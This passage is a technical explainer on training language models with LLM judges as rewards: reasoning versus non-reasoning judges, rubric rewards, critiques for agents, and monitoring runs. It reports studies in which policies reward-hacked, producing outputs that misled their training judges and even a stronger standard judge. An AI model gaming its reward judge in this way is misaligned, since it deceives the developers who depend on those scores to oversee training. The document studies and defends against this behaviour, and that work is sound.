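A developer can run all these checks on a fixed set of answers before training starts. But during training, the judge scores new answers from a policy that is being trained to score higher with that judge, so the judge can become less accurate even if nobody changes it.

### The judge inside the training loop

With GRPO, the policy writes groups of answers, the judge critiques and scores each answer, and the scores become the advantages. In this basic setup, the critiques affect the policy only through the scores.

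The policy generates new answers at every training step, so the judge must score them throughout the run. A judge that reasons at length can need as much computation as the policy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge accounted for about 3,840 of the 7,680 GPU-hours.

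Comparing answers in pairs takes even more compute. Each answer's reward is its win rate against the others in its group, and a group of eight has 28 pairs. On the same hardware, training with a pairwise judge took Liu and colleagues about six times as long.

Win rates also don't show whether the policy is improving. Every comparison has one winner, so the rewards in a group average one half whether the answers are good or bad. To measure progress, the researchers had to compare the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

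### An experiment with a known standard

Without a trusted measure of a policy's answers, it is hard to tell whether a judge has trained the policy well. Liu and colleagues used a strong model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as that measure. They had it score answers from 0 to 9, trained smaller judges on those scores, and trained policies with those judges. Then gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. If a policy's score from its own judge rises while its score from gpt-oss-120b falls, the policy is reward hacking.

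The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 scored answers. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, which is called *distillation*. They then trained with GRPO, using the reward

$$R = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score and $s$ is the standard judge's. A score that is off by one earns 0.99, and a score that is off by three earns 0.89. Output with no valid score earns −1. This second stage mainly fixed the format. Before it, 5–10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because they repeated themselves or never ended. Afterwards, fewer than 1% were.

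The researchers used these judges to train three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The reward was the judge's expected score.

After fine-tuning, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the standard judge about equally well on a fixed set of 738 examples. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, and also counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 out of 100, and the reasoning judges scored 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion.

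The judges behaved very differently in training. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge hacked its reward. Most of these policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the standard judge rose at first and then fell. With a larger judge, the standard judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. The researchers also tried penalizing drift from the starting model, using four penalty strengths with the largest judge, but the policy hacked its reward each time.

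When policies were trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, their scores from the standard judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, reached a higher peak than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but their scores then declined too.

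However, the high scores came from outputs that misled judges, including judges not used in training.

The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that reasoning judges were better at producing policies that the standard judge scored highly, and those scores were wrong. Distillation may have passed on the standard judge's weaknesses along with its skills, so that whatever caused the small judge to misgrade an answer also caused the large one to misgrade it.

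### Why similar judges trained different policies

Liu and colleagues then varied how they built the judges. The last column shows how the resulting policies fared when the standard judge graded them:

| Judge | Agreement | Result for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
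| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | More reward hacking than with 200 tokens |
| 8B, distilled, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the full-length judge |
| 8B, distilled, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |
| 4B, distilled, full-length reasoning | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |

Policies trained with the judge that had the highest agreement on the fixed set hacked their reward, while policies trained with a judge almost four points lower had scores that kept rising. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement would have picked one of the judges that failed.

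Distillation made the clearest difference. Two 4-billion-parameter judges, one with distillation and one without, differed by less than a point in agreement but had opposite effects on their policies. Reasoning wasn't enough unless the judge had learned its reasoning from the standard judge. An untrained Qwen3-4B reasoning judge was also little use. Its policies quickly got higher scores from it, but their scores from the standard judge showed only limited improvement.

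In the rubric test, the standard judge wrote criteria for each prompt, and the non-reasoning judge used them in its training and when scoring the policy. The rubrics raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but the fine-tuned judge gained only two points, and policies trained on its scores still hacked the reward. Because this judge wrote no reasoning, the test doesn't show how much rubrics would help a judge that does.

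Pairwise judges with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The reasoning judge agreed with the standard judge on 94.8% of pairs, and the non-reasoning judge did so on 90.0%. Only the policy trained with the reasoning judge ended with a high score from the standard judge, and it too got that score by misleading the standard judge. The researchers ran this test with only one policy because of the cost.

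Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning may be critical. This fits with Wang and colleagues' finding that supervising a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts produced a better policy for creative writing. But Wang's judge learned from human reasons, whereas Liu's judges learned from another model that turned out to be exploitable.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) later found the opposite ranking of the two kinds of judge. It used trained judges and policies, all with 4 billion parameters, and rated the policies with a separate "gold" Elo score. The policy trained with an answer-only judge peaked at 961, while the one trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge scored 542, so training the reasoning judge no longer helped.

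The two experiments are hard to reconcile. Liu and colleagues' policies made most of their gains after step 700, so a comparison at step 460 would have missed them. But those late gains were the misleading ones, so missing them would not have mattered. Both studies show that the judge with the best score on a fixed test isn't always the best source of rewards. A developer therefore has to compare judges by training small policies with them and independently checking the policies' answers.

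### What AI developers say they do

Developers of large models already use written judgments as rewards, usually alongside rewards that a program can check. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, judged its own answers to open-ended requests by comparing them in pairs using several rubrics. Some rubrics applied to every request, and others came from human annotators. During training, Moonshot kept using tasks with checkable results to update the model's judging, so that its judgments on subjective tasks would stay tied to outside evidence.

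Some of K2's rules targeted known forms of reward hacking. For example, answers could not begin by complimenting the user or the question. Other rules discouraged disclaimers and hedging. As a result, the judge could favor confident answers even when the question was ambiguous, and the policy could learn to overstate its certainty.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader system for the next model. Rules provide the reward where a solution can be checked, as in reasoning and many agent tasks. Generative reward models provide it for general requests. They also add finer distinctions to the checked results for coding agents, search agents, and agents that produce documents or other finished work. These models assess qualities that are hard to write rules for, such as whether an answer has the right amount of detail or a webpage looks good. To limit reward hacking, Moonshot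 uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, so the policy can't adapt to just one. The report gives no figures in its description of the method for how much this helps.

DeepSeek went further and discarded scalar reward models for the hard-to-verify tasks on which DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers, according to *What DeepSeek V4 Says About Training Platforms*, a blog post by Fireworks AI, which sells model training and hosting. Reasoning judges are also used in safety training. Liu and colleagues cite deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published in 2024, as a successful example.

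These accounts show that the technique is practical for very large models. The developers changed many other parts of training at the same time, so we can't tell from these accounts how much the judge contributed.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric reward replaces one broad judgment with several narrow ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write the criteria for each question after reading a reference answer. It sorts them into four groups:

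- *Essential* criteria cover facts or safety checks that an answer can't do without.
- *Important* criteria cover reasoning and completeness.
- *Optional* criteria cover style and extra depth.
- *Pitfalls* are common mistakes or omissions.

The program then has to combine the results into one number. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) does this for agents that search the web and write research reports. A judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the program rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average:

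$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $s_k$ is the rescaled score for criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its importance. Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a report scores 4, 2 and 0 on them. The rescaled scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the rubric reward is (3 + 1 + 0)/6 = 0.67.

The full reward is

$$R = 0.5R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2R_{\text{format}} + 0.2R_{\text{citations}} + 0.1R_{\text{search}}$$

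If each part of the reward can range from 0 to 1, a report that fails every criterion can still score 0.5 for format, citations and use of search, as much as a report that meets every criterion but scores zero on the other three parts. If formatting is easier for the policy to improve than content, its total reward can rise while its reports stay poor. Developers should therefore track each part separately.

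In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), if a program can check a criterion, the judge only finds the relevant value in the answer and passes it to the program. For other criteria, the judge writes one or two sentences of reasoning and then gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. When a program does the checking, the judge can still copy the wrong value, but a convincing explanation can't lead it to approve an incorrect one.

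Rubrics can also have gaps that appear only during training. *AMARIS* (2026) has a language model read individual answers from the policy, look for flaws in the rubric that might explain any bad habits, and suggest changes. If the rubric rewards wordiness, for instance, the model might suggest subtracting a point from any answer longer than three paragraphs unless the user asked for length. Only some of the criteria can change, which limits how far the standard can drift.

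### Critiques as feedback for agents

An agent may search the web, open several pages and run a program before it answers. If only the final answer is rewarded, an attempt that fails at the last step gets the same score as one that was wrong from the start. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to assess the whole attempt. The judge reasons about what the agent did, writes a short critique of the flaws, and gives a score from 0 to 1, without seeing the correct answer.

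The judge and the agent both started from Qwen3-8B. The judge first learned from 28,000 judgments by GPT-OSS-120B, then trained with GRPO on another 90,000 examples. The agent's reward was

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{judge}}$$

If the answer check gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward for a wrong answer can never exceed 0.3, however highly the judge scores the attempt. This limits the harm when an attempt misleads the judge, as long as the answer check is reliable.

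Fan and colleagues also gave the critiques to the agent. In one version, an untrained agent read the critique and tried again. In another, the agent trained on its first and revised attempts in the same GRPO group. The critiques were available only during training, so the finished agent had to answer without them.

The table shows the share of questions answered correctly on three tests of agents that search for information:

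| Agent | GAIA (text) | WebWalkerQA | xbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4% | 29.0% | 9.0% |
| Untrained, revising after a critique | 25.2% | 35.5% | 15.0% |
| Trained without the judge | 34.0% | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| Trained with the judge's scores | 36.9% | 45.3% | 41.0% |
| Trained with scores and critiques | 43.7% | 46.2% | 43.0% |

The scores improved results on all three tests, and adding the critiques improved them further. This further gain was large only on GAIA, where it amounted to seven more correct answers on the 103-question text version. On the other two tests it was two points or less. The version with critiques also trained on twice as many attempts per question, because each first attempt had a revision, which may explain part of the improvement.

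The untrained agent also did better when it revised its answers after a critique, but training helped it much more.

### Monitoring a training run

Developers can't tell from the training judge's own scores whether training is working, so they need evidence other than the reward. Nearly all of Liu and colleagues' policies ended with very high scores from their training judges, including the ones that the standard judge rated worst.

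**People should compare answers throughout the run.** Before training, the developer should set aside prompts that the policy never trains on. At regular intervals, people compare the current policy's answers with the starting model's, without knowing which is which. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error on the win rate is about seven points, enough to detect a serious decline. One early check isn't enough, because in Liu and colleagues' experiment the reasoning-judge policies were still improving slowly at step 500 and changed sharply hundreds of steps later. Human checks matter most because the standard judge in that experiment, a much larger model than the training judges, gave the misleading outputs high scores.

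**It helps to add a second judge from another family.** This judge should never supply rewards, so that the policy isn't trained directly on its scores. It would have caught the failures with non-reasoning judges, where scores from the training judge and the standard judge diverged. It may not catch the other kind of failure, since the Llama policy also misled GPT-4.1. However, GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b, and Liu and colleagues didn't report the same test with a judge from another company. A low score from the second judge is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than a high score is of good output.

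**A judge should be tested on the policy's current answers.** In Liu and colleagues' experiment, agreement on 738 fixed examples didn't predict which judges would fail. A fixed set also can't show that the policy has begun to write differently. Pan and colleagues point out that even a small change in wording can produce text unlike any the reward model was trained on, which helps explain why rephrasing an answer can change its score. At each check, people should label a sample of new answers and compare their labels with the judge's. Self-reward fidelity applies the same idea to a model that rewards itself.

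**Reading the highest-scoring answers can reveal misleading outputs.** Liu and colleagues discovered the misleading outputs by reading them, after the scores had suggested a success. The pattern was consistent across the 100 examples they inspected, so reading ten would probably have been enough. Less common patterns take more reading. If a pattern affects one answer in ten, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one case. Sampling only the top-scoring answers should find it sooner if the pattern is the reason for their high scores. A model can help with the reading, as in *AMARIS*, but it can be misled too, so people should read some of the answers themselves.

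Several signs justify stopping a run:

- **The training judge's scores rise while human ratings or the second judge's scores fall.** This was the pattern with every non-reasoning judge.
- **Scores suddenly start to rise much faster.** In Liu and colleagues' experiment, this happened after 700 to 1,000 steps, when the policies had probably discovered how to mislead the judge. The developer should pause and read the new answers before continuing.
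- **Almost every answer gets the maximum score.** GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it magnifies tiny differences. If seven answers score 9.0 and one scores 8.9, the last gets an advantage of −2.65, exactly as if it had scored 1.0. From then on, the policy is learning mostly from noise in the judge's scores.
- **One part of a combined reward accounts for most of the gain.** With *DEEPRUBRIC*'s weights, for example, better formatting and citations could raise the total while the rubric score stays the same.

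After stopping, the developer should go back to the last saved policy that people rated well and fix the judge before resuming. Rewriting the judge's instructions may not be enough. Liu and colleagues' prompt already told the judge to give very low scores to answers designed to manipulate it, and their later attempts to strengthen the prompt also failed. They suggest training the judge on misleading answers or combining several judges and prompts, but they tested neither.
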